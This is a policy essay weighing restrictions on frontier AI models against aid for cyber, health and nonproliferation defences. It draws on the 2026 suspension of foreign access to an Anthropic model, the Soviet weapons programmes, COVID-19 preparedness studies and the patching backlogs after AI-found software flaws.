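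The order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had told officials that his researchers used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order took a tool from defenders abroad while attackers could still use others that worked as well.

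Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the legal tool was probably a private letter telling the company that it needed a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to exclude every foreigner, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

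Allies thus received the same treatment as adversaries. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight. A spokesman for the European Commission said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to some American organisations. A foreign customer could reasonably conclude that in an emergency it would lose access along with everyone else and regain it later than American customers.

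### What governments and analysts said they would do

The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the order as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support home-grown companies such as Mistral, an AI developer in Paris. A comment for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, predicted that excluded countries might turn elsewhere, probably to China. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues for putting resilience before restriction by funding faster patching and stronger infrastructure, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

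Others advised moving closer to the United States. An article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, recommended that Australia seek privileged access through its alliance with Washington. It compared frontier models to fighter aircraft, noting that the United States sold Australia the F-35 but never the F-22. It therefore advised Australia to also invest in partnerships with countries such as Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and Canada, and to supply enough minerals and computing infrastructure that other countries need Australia too.

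Just before the June order, Chatham House considered two choices for middle powers. A middle power could align itself with the United States or China and offer data or energy in return for access. That might bring real benefits, but the superpower could still withhold its best model in a crisis. Chatham House preferred that middle powers negotiate as a bloc, which could let them appeal to AI companies' interest in keeping their customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. This seems more promising for the European Union, with its large market, than for a group of low-income countries whose combined spending on AI would matter little to AI companies.

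All of these are recommendations, predictions or threats, and none of them records a cancelled contract or a ministry moving its work to a Chinese model. The European Union even moved closer to the United States in those weeks, joining the American-led Pax Silica on 25 June while the order was still in force. This shows that anger at a supplier and closer ties with it can coexist, though not that officials had forgiven Washington, since they had presumably prepared the signing long before.

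The June order was a poor test of the critics' claim because it was brief and customers had little reason to switch to a Chinese supplier. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could use a slightly weaker one. For those who needed the strongest hacking capabilities, the nearest equivalent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another American model, and China had nothing comparable. A restriction that lasted two years, when a good Chinese alternative existed, could have a very different result.

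Even a rise in the use of Chinese models after June would not by itself show that exclusion caused it. Stimson says that Global Majority countries are already adopting Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A clinic in Lagos that chooses one to save money would have done so without any American order. Comparing countries that lost access with similar countries that kept it would help isolate the effect of exclusion, but the June shutdown affected everyone at once.

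### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Most of its 29 initial signatories were low- and middle-income countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), an article on the trade site Auton AI News. The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development, whereas Western-led bodies focus more on safety and rights.

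Chinese diplomacy had been moving towards an organisation like this for years before the June order, so the timing alone doesn't show that the order prompted it. China published its principles for governing AI in 2023. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe AI, co-sponsored by more than 120 countries. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. This looks like the outbidding that Colgan and Miller describe, though a non-binding resolution costs much less to offer than a reactor.

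Joining the Chinese organisation also does not mean switching to Chinese suppliers. A member can still buy American cloud services and attend the UN's dialogue on AI. Twenty-nine countries had joined by the launch, while the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found 118 outside seven leading governance initiatives, so most of the excluded countries had not joined.

The organisation's importance will depend on what it delivers. The need is large. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that researchers and developers in all of Africa had access to fewer than 1,000 advanced chips. Mills' account, published two months after the launch, mentions no chips, models or training that members had received. A shipment of a few thousand chips to a shared African centre would be strong evidence that China was supplying computing power that others had not. It would also show that China could spare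 the chips, which is uncertain while its own developers are short of computing power.

### What a rival's offer costs

Countries that leave an American supplier because it can cut them off may find that a Chinese supplier can too. The British defence institute RUSI (2025) reports that China withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker, in December 2024, and steered drone production towards Russia and away from Ukraine. China had won drone customers by asking them few questions, but by then it was using its dominance as leverage.

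Aspen Digital makes a similar point about AI. Chinese companies such as Huawei offer governments complete systems for surveillance, public services and "smart cities", which officials can use without much local expertise. The companies provide some training but focus on spreading Chinese products, and the host country comes to rely on Chinese data centres and software. Chinese companies may also gain access to sensitive government and personal data. Most of these concerns apply to American cloud companies as well, so they are a better argument for using several suppliers than for using an American one.

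The argument that relying on a rival supplier creates dependence is strong for data centres, drones and hosted models. It is weaker for open-weight models, because the country has its own copy of the weights wherever the supplier is based. Even so, a ministry that quarrelled with Beijing might not get the next version or the chips to run it.

### When every supplier is afraid

Exclusion is most likely to fail when the rival gains from selling and does not fear the result. China gained money and influence by selling armed drones, and a few drones in Iraq or Egypt were little threat to it. A customer with a nuclear weapon worried Moscow and Washington more, so they could cooperate on limits while competing for allies. Russia later took over much of the civilian reactor market, but it does not supply bomb designs with its reactors, so the most important restriction remains even when a buyer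 switches supplier.

Fear of a technology spreading restrains suppliers only if it outweighs the profits from selling it. In the 1970s, France, Canada and West Germany did not want nuclear weapons to spread, yet they sold sensitive technology because each judged its exports by its own standards. Suppliers moved closer together only after US pressure and stricter common rules.

The best candidates for a shared restriction seem to be AI models that could help someone make a pathogen, because an epidemic could reach the supplier's own cities. Agreeing to restrict models that can hack is harder because, as The Strategist observes, every developed country has offensive cyber abilities and none wants to help its rivals find and repair their weak points. A government with a model like Mythos would therefore want to use it while keeping it from other states. In The Strategist's view, if a Chinese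 company had built such a model first, China would have let the Ministry of State Security make full use of it before any release.

If so, Chinese developers may not stay generous. The Strategist explains their open-weight releases as a way to win customers while they are behind, and a company that caught up would have less need to give away its best models. Excluded countries would then be unable to get at least the most dangerous models from either the United States or China. A developer that remained slightly behind could still publish a model capable of serious attacks, so the American and Chinese governments would also have to agree on which weights nobody should publish. They have at least some reason to talk, and Chatham House reported that at their summit in May 2026 they said they would reopen a dialogue on AI safety that had been paused since 2024.

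## Whether assistance makes recipients and others safer

If restrictions on AI last only months, a country's safety depends heavily on what assistance can achieve before and after they fail. Donors usually report how much they spent and how many people they trained, but neither number measures safety. A course for two hundred hospital technicians, for example, improves security only if attacks on their hospitals then fail more often or do less damage.

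Researchers have looked for effects like this in aid that secured Soviet weapons and in preparations for epidemics, and found some, but disagree about the causes. Aid for cyber defence is closer to what countries need against AI-enabled attacks, but its effects are harder to measure.

### Soviet weapons and the people who built them

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The United States began paying to secure and destroy them under a programme called Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. RFE/RL reports that Washington successfully pushed for all the weapons to return to Russia. By the end of 1996 none remained in the other three countries. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for roughly twenty bombs.

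Anyone with access can easily check these results by counting warheads before and after. Removing uranium from a warehouse also eliminates the risk of its theft from there. American money was only one cause, since Ukraine also received security assurances and Russia wanted the warheads back. But the new governments could hardly have afforded the work themselves, so the aid probably made it faster and safer.

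Weapons scientists were harder to secure than warheads. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills to countries seeking weapons. In 1992, Russia and Western governments established the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research.

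Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes to test whether Western grants worked. Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, about 21 per cent of the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Among those with a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider it, compared with 25 per cent of those without one. Since the two groups were the same size, these rates average 18.5 per cent, so the 21 per cent presumably comes from a different weighting of the answers.

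A conference paper with the same title adds that grants from Russian sources made no such difference. If so, money alone does not explain the result. Scientists may have valued their contacts abroad or hoped for another Western grant.

The scientists who won grants may also have differed from the others before they received any money. A physicist with good English and friends in the United States is more likely to win a Western grant, and may be less tempted by a job in North Korea. Comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants would have reduced this problem, since both groups wanted Western money. But only about 70 people in the sample had applied and failed, and the 25 per cent figure combines them with people who never applied.

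The survey's sample and funding raise further doubts about its findings. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey probably missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. The programme being evaluated also paid for the survey, and scientists who depended on its grants had a reason to give reassuring answers.

Saying that one would consider a job abroad is also different from taking one. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets so far, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Less is known about the biologists. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United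 States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

Knowledge could spread even if every scientist stayed at home, because foreign students could come to them. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 the Russian government, citing national security, closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A Western grant might have kept a professor there without changing whom he taught.

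This kind of aid also needs the recipient's continuing consent. Nearly twenty years after the science centre opened, Russia was planning to leave it. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links this to the declining political influence of Russian scientists.

Ball and Gerber's result is encouraging, and halving willingness would be a large effect even if better-connected scientists account for part of it. But the aid had the same purpose as a restriction, since it paid people to guard or destroy dangerous material and to keep dangerous skills at home. This is good evidence that a donor can pay to slow the spread of a technology, but little evidence about whether general development aid would do the same.

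### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Epidemics offer a more direct test of whether a country's own defences protect it. In October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. If preparation saves lives, countries with high scores should have had fewer COVID-19 deaths, after allowing for other differences.

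Early studies did not find that countries with better preparedness scores reported fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation (r = 0.31), meaning that countries with better scores tended to report more deaths.

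One reason is that prepared countries count deaths more completely. They have laboratories that can confirm infections and officials who record causes of death, while some countries with weak systems missed so many deaths that the true number was 50 to 100 times the reported one. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for older people.

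The result also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied Britain and the major European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates (r = 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (r = −0.55). An outbreak that reaches well-connected countries first can make preparation look harmful for several months. Goldschmidt's sample was small, but these countries kept broadly similar statistics, so differences in how they counted deaths are less likely to explain the change.

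Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, the number above what would have been normal without the pandemic, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had at American COVID-19 death rates:

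ratio = D / Σᵢ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here D is the country's excess deaths, uᵢ is the American death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people in that group in the country. If a country's mix of ages would produce 10,000 deaths at American rates and it had 20,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 2.

With this measure, better-prepared countries did better (r = −0.39). Most of the change came from adjusting for age. When Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths without that adjustment, the correlation was still slightly positive (r = 0.11).

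*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries' preparedness scores with their deaths over the first 300 days of their outbreaks, controlling for income. A 10 per cent higher score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After correcting for incomplete data, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Only the last estimate was close to statistically significant.

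Ledesma's study found a large association. After controlling for income, a score 5 points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower. Sub-Saharan Africa's average score was 32.9, compared with 65.8 in high-income countries. Closing that gap would correspond to a drop of about 1.4 in the ratio, roughly half of sub-Saharan Africa's average of 2.85.

But this result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths, the link disappeared. Many poor countries do not record all deaths, so statisticians have to estimate the rest. The choice of method is especially important because those countries also tend to have low preparedness scores. Two of the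 researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had an interest in the index's success because they had written its 2021 edition, though they reported the unfavourable result themselves.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, reduced the problem by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the score mainly reflects how rich and well governed a country is.

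That may be right, but dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect. The sample also leaves out most of the poorest countries, because few of them have complete records. It is therefore weak evidence of what a new surveillance laboratory would do in a country that has none.

Ledesma's and Jang's studies both found that the most important part of the index was the one covering government effectiveness, political stability, infrastructure and public trust. In Ledesma's study, it had the strongest link with lower mortality and was the only part still linked to it under the other death estimates. The United States illustrates why this part matters, because it had the highest overall score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma's study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame policies that differed from state to state, rules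 that delayed testing, and confused public messages.

This supports the development school's view that institutions matter. It is less encouraging for donors, who cannot supply an effective government, though they can supply a laboratory in two years.

Comparing countries at one moment also leaves many differences between them unexplained. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, instead compared changes over time in 191 countries, which removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as geography. They found that progress in health security made health systems more resilient during the pandemic. This is closer to what a donor wants to know, although a more resilient health system does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

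Even the favourable studies measure preparedness, not aid. A country may score well because it paid for its own laboratories, or receive a great deal of aid without improving.

### Outbreaks that stayed local

Helping other countries with epidemics might also protect the donor. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the United States increased its funding for health security abroad. Local health services contained ten Ebola outbreaks between 2016 and 2023. *Containing outbreaks at their source* (Kostova, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) compared about $2.52 billion of this funding with the American exports that another large epidemic might have disrupted. Using the losses of 2014 as a benchmark, the researchers estimated that each dollar of aid corresponded to about $4.64 in avoided export losses.

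This puts a dollar value on the mechanism behind the weak-link argument for development. But the researchers, who work for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, call the comparison illustrative. It doesn't show that American aid contained the outbreaks, or that each would otherwise have become as damaging as the earlier epidemic. If the avoided losses were only a fifth of the benchmark, the return would fall to about 93 cents per dollar. However, the calculation leaves out lives saved and every benefit to other countries, so even 93 cents might be a good return.

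The benefits of such aid can end when the funding does. In early 2025 the Trump administration ended about 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency. Mirugwe (2026), in *The cost of blind spots*, argues that this weakened outbreak detection around the world. USAID had paid for disease surveillance, laboratories, training and the rapid transport of samples. Trained technicians keep their skills when funding ends, but they cannot test samples that are no longer delivered.

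### Laboratories that bring their own risk

Some preparations for epidemics create a new hazard, because each new laboratory for studying dangerous pathogens is another place where an accident can happen. These high-containment laboratories have sealed rooms, filtered air and strict procedures. In 2004, staff at a virus institute in Beijing caught SARS at work and passed it to people outside, one of whom died. A donor who pays to build a laboratory but not for twenty years of maintenance and training could leave the country less safe than before.

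COVID-19 deaths are a poor test of this danger. Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between mortality and the index's separate score for biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents, after controlling for income. One would expect this result even if biosafety prevents many accidents, because the study measured deaths from a pandemic that reached almost every country, wherever it began.

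A donor can avoid much of the risk by choosing the kind of laboratory carefully. Technicians can often test an inactivated sample for genetic material without growing the virus. In Ledesma's study, the ability to test for important diseases was linked to slightly lower mortality after controlling for income. A country that needs early warning could therefore begin with diagnostic laboratories and a reliable way to send them samples, and leave the most dangerous research to a few well-funded sites.

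### Measuring cyber defence

The World Bank and other donors have supported assessments that use a maturity model from the University of Oxford. Assessors interview officials, companies and others, then rate the country on five levels, from start-up to dynamic, in areas such as law, training and technical standards. A second assessment some years later can show whether the country has set up a response team or passed a law on cybercrime. Donors can also use it to see what is missing.

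A better rating does not show that fewer attacks succeed, because the rating, like the health index, mostly measures things that ought to help. It is also open to the same errors. A new response team will discover intrusions that nobody noticed before, so a country's recorded attacks may rise as its defences improve. Richer countries tend to have better ratings, but they also have more for criminals to steal.

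Health researchers could correct for bad reporting by estimating excess deaths, because a death usually leaves some trace even if nobody knows its cause. Cyber defence researchers have no equivalent method, because an intruder who copies patients' records may never appear in any statistics, and a hospital that pays a ransom may keep quiet about it.

Severe attacks are also rare in any one place. Suppose a donor helps twenty clinics this year and another twenty next year, and compares the two groups in the meantime. If the help has no effect and each clinic has a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack in a year, the donor should expect one attack in each group. Even if the help halved the risk, there could easily be one attack in each group, or none at all. A country like Costa Rica might look safe for a decade before losing 2.4 per cent of its GDP to one campaign.

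Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by measuring something that happens more often. They could record how many days each clinic takes to install a fix for its records software, scan the internet for machines with known flaws, or time how long staff need to restore patient files in a drill. With twenty clinics in each group, a fall in installation time from ninety days to seven would be obvious. Choosing at random which clinics get help first would also prevent the donor from starting with the best-run ones.

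A faster repair does not guarantee security, but the two are strongly connected in this case. Epoch AI's tests with Firefox showed that an open-weight model can turn a published repair into an attack on people who have not installed it, so each day that a clinic saves leaves attackers one day less to exploit the flaw. It is much less certain that policies such as national strategies or awareness campaigns reduce successful attacks, and an evaluator would need better evidence before calling them a success.

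### The AI programmes now running

The largest plan is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP (2026) announced in October that the initiative would begin in five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. UNDP describes the partners as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years. They will look for promising projects, prepare them for financing and connect governments with investors. UNDP says the capital already exists and needs a shared focus, so some of the $1 billion may be money that investors would have spent anyway.

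In October the partners were still moving "from launch to delivery", and UNDP's announcement reports no spending and gives no figure for cyber defence, incident response or testing AI systems. Its examples are advice for farmers in their own languages, payment and credit tools for traders, quality control in factories and support for medical decisions in clinics. These could do a great deal of good, but they would also put more clinics and traders online, where attackers can reach them.

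The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI in Africa at the G20 summit in November 2025. A year later, an official said that roughly 10 per cent was "being currently deployed", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). That would be about $100 million, although the phrase could include loans agreed but not yet paid out. Project enquiries had already exceeded $1 billion.

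Most of that interest came from Emirati companies. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which helps them sell abroad, can lend money directly to governments that buy their products. An African health ministry might get a useful system this way, but it would have to repay the loan, and the supplier would have more reason to sell the ministry software than to train its security staff. The official did not say what share was for security.

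The smallest of these funds comes closest to addressing AI's risks. In November 2026, South Korea and the Asian Development Bank signed an agreement for a $20 million trust fund. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that the fund will pay for technical help, research and the preparation of larger projects. Its tasks include assessing whether countries can identify and manage the risks of AI. WAM gives no breakdown of the money and reports no spending, but the fund had only just begun. Even if half the fund went to risk management, split evenly among ten countries, each would get $1 million.

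In 2024, the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a global fund for AI. Governments have also started a network of institutions for AI capacity-building, following a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, 14 countries had nominated institutions, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Rwanda and Vietnam. A network can share courses and expertise cheaply, but it needs funding to pay technicians' salaries.

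The Emirati and African plans together suggest that AI aid is on a billion-dollar scale, but the amount shown to reach defenders is far smaller and may be close to nothing. Spending on data centres and farming tools should not count as protection against attackers just because it involves AI.

Meanwhile, aid as a whole was shrinking. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that aid from its main donor group fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record. The previous year's total was $215.1 billion (OECD, 2026), so aid fell by about $41 billion, roughly 2,000 times the size of the Korean fund. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Direct aid from the group's members to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 per cent. The OECD projected that aid would fall by a further 5.8 per cent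 in 2026.

Core contributions to the UN system fell by 27 per cent, while those to regional development banks rose by 11.9 per cent. AI programmes run by the African and Asian banks may therefore have steadier funding than those that depend on UN agencies. But the hospital also depends on other aid. If the government loses the aid that paid for nurses or electricity, it may cut the hospital's computer technician first.

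### What access leaves out

A November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI examined what countries need to benefit from the technology. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, access to AI does not by itself ensure a benefit. Computing power, models and the number of people trained matter, but countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. AI tools designed for particular tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

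Besides the weaker safety protections in some languages, the panel found that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented ones. A health ministry could therefore give all its nurses an assistant that works well in English tests but gives worse advice and is easier to misuse in the language their patients speak. A donor that measured success by the number of nurses with access would miss both problems.

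The panel suggests test questions written with native speakers, so that a country can check a system in its own language and circumstances. The tests cost little compared with a data centre, and they measure how the system behaves rather than how many people have it. A ministry could run them before buying a system and again after each update. The results would not reveal every danger, but they would give the ministry grounds to refuse a bad product or demand a fix.

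One example from the Emirati fund's forum came closer to this standard. A researcher from Abu Dhabi described a model that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. He reported that it would have cut radiologists' workload by 80 per cent over two years without missing a scan that showed disease. The team ran it alongside doctors, who still made the decisions, and checked it on more than 70,000 images from people of African origin. These are the developer's own figures, and they concern health, not security. Still, a donor would learn much more from similar tests of an AI system's resistance to attack than from counting users.

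### What the clearer successes had in common

The removal of Soviet warheads has the clearest result of any programme discussed here, and its aim was narrow. Everyone involved knew which weapons were dangerous and where most of them were, and could tell when the work was done. A donor who wants to "strengthen digital resilience" has no comparable way to tell when the work is done. A narrow aim also makes donors less likely to help the wrong project, as the IAEA may have done when its broader technical help included work on the nuclear fuel cycle.

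This comparison is somewhat unfair to broad programmes, because a narrow aim makes success easier both to achieve and to see. Aid that improved a country's civil service for twenty years might have saved more people from COVID-19 than any laboratory, given how closely mortality was correlated with government effectiveness, but no evaluator could have traced those lives to the aid. The evidence therefore favours narrow programmes for results that a donor can verify within a few years, but it does not show that broad development is useless for security.

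Most of these defences need long-term funding because people must keep running them. The science centre supported Russian researchers for years, and their reduced willingness to leave probably depended on expecting more grants. Disease surveillance stops when nobody pays to collect samples. Similarly, a two-year project could train somebody to look after the hospital's computers, but she might then leave for a bank that pays three times as much. Warhead removal is an exception because a destroyed weapon stays destroyed after the donor leaves.

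Checks have to measure the right thing. The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, the parent of the exports office, has reserved time on satellites that use AI to monitor its building projects around the world. The satellites can show whether a data centre has a roof, but not whether anyone has installed the latest repairs inside it.

A cyber programme could have a narrow aim, long-term funding and useful checks at modest cost. A donor might choose one hazard, such as known flaws in hospital software, and pay a regional team for ten years to find affected hospitals and help them install repairs. Outside testers could scan the same systems every month and publish the average delay in installing repairs, without naming hospitals that were still vulnerable. If the delay did not fall, the donor would know within a year and could change the programme before spending the rest of the money.

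## When one policy can stand in for the other

A donor that helps hospitals install security patches within a week might prevent the same attack as a government that keeps a flaw-finding model from criminals. Whether the donor's work makes the government's unnecessary depends on how well the hospitals can already defend themselves, whether the help also reaches attackers, and how soon each policy takes effect. A simple formula, which uses made-up numbers and comes from no published study, illustrates how much these factors matter.

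### A model of expected harm

Let H be the harm that a country can expect in a year:

H = N × a × (1 − d) × L

Here N is the number of actors who want to do harm, a is the share of them able to attack, d is the chance that defences stop an attack, and L is the loss from each successful attack. Suppose 100 groups want to attack hospitals, a fifth of them are able to, defences stop half of the attacks, and each successful attack causes one unit of loss. H is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1, or 10.

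A restriction that halves a reduces H to 5. Capacity-building that raises d to 0.75 also reduces H to 5, so in this case either policy could replace the other. Capacity-building might also lower N, if people with better prospects are less tempted by crime.

But aid can also make some attackers more capable. If the aid that raises d to 0.75 also raises a to 0.3, H is 7.5 and half the benefit is lost. If it raises a to 0.4, H is back at 10.

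Restriction matters more to a country with weak defences. Suppose a training programme raises the share of attacks such a country stops from one in ten to two in ten. This lowers H from 18 to 16, while halving a would lower it to 9. To match the restriction, the programme would have to raise d to 0.55. The country can also tolerate much less leakage, because raising a from 0.2 to 0.225 would cancel the benefit of the training.

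These figures don't account for time. Suppose that in the country with H at 10, a restriction halves H for 12 months and then fails because somebody publishes an equivalent model. A training programme that starts on the same day takes 12 months to raise d to 0.75. Over two years, the annual rate of harm is 5 and then 10 with the restriction alone, and 10 and then 5 with the training alone, so each averages 7.5. With both policies, the rate is 5 in each year.

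If the restriction lasts only six months, which is closer to how far open-weight models have recently lagged in hacking, the rate returns to 10 for half a year before the defences are ready, and the average is 6.25.

In the 12-month example, each policy lowers the average by 2.5 whether or not the other is in place, so their benefits add up. If both worked at the same time, their effects would overlap, and each would prevent less harm than it would alone. They become complements in the full sense only if restriction makes the defensive work better, for instance by letting engineers search for flaws with a model that criminals do not yet have.

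The formula treats a and d as independent, but a stronger model also gets past defences that would have stopped a weaker one. Nor does it account for attackers' choice of targets. A clinic that improves its security may just send them to its neighbour. The formula also ignores the useful work that a restriction prevents, and it adds up losses without showing who bears them. H is an average, so it can be the same for a thousand small thefts as for a small chance of a terrible epidemic.

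### Adaptation and the time available for it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through a series of steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that then has wider effects. Governments can act on the first two steps by changing which capabilities exist and who has them. Societal adaptation means reducing the expected damage from a capability without changing how far it spreads.

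Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful.

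In the formula, avoidance lowers N or a, defence raises d and remedy lowers L. Capacity-building can therefore do more than the worked examples show. A hospital that learns to restore its records overnight suffers a smaller loss even if it stops no more attacks than before.

Adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper to develop. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3, whose training used an exceptional amount for 2020. A government trying to control every model above that level would have to supervise more small developers each year. Bernardi and colleagues still call adaptation a complement to such controls and recommend releasing frontier models in stages. Their paper offers a way to look for defences but does not measure how well those defences work.

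In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy analyst Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available between knowing what a new capability will let bad actors do and those actors obtaining it. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive to reach, but any fixed capability soon becomes cheap to reach.

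To show why this matters, Toner imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have not had this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes them as enormously costly, but at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium.

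Toner reads *Superintelligence Strategy* as a call to prevent dangerous models from spreading for an indefinite period, although Hendrycks and colleagues also say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. Toner also supports short delays, so in practice they disagree mostly about how long restrictions should last and how intrusive they should be.

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it sooner. Suppose defences take 18 months to build and a restriction lasts 12 months. An accurate forecast six months before the restriction begins would give defenders the time they need. Extending the restriction by six months would do the same, but the forecast would not deny anyone the technology. Forecasts can be wrong, though, and ministries often fail to act on them. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast,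 or if a new technique suddenly makes existing public models much better at hacking.

### Cyberattacks

Defences against hacking can improve quickly where someone has the staff to fix the software. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

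Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, were much slower. Anthropic estimated in the same update that it had told them about 530 serious flaws and that they had patched 75. It expected more repairs soon, because most projects were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number strange and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

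The backlog was still growing in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 (about 0.6 per cent) marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, may have missed repairs that nobody entered in the ledger. Many findings were also not worth fixing. About 1,650 were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. Developers therefore fixed more than 0.6 per cent of the real flaws. A generous correction would still leave far more flaws found than repaired, and finding a flaw does not raise d until somebody repairs it.

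The firm that wrote the hospital's records program may do better than the volunteers because it would be working on its own code. Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its publicly available models, and said they were fast partly because they owned the code. The firm would still need an engineer to check each repair and make sure that forty clinics installed it.

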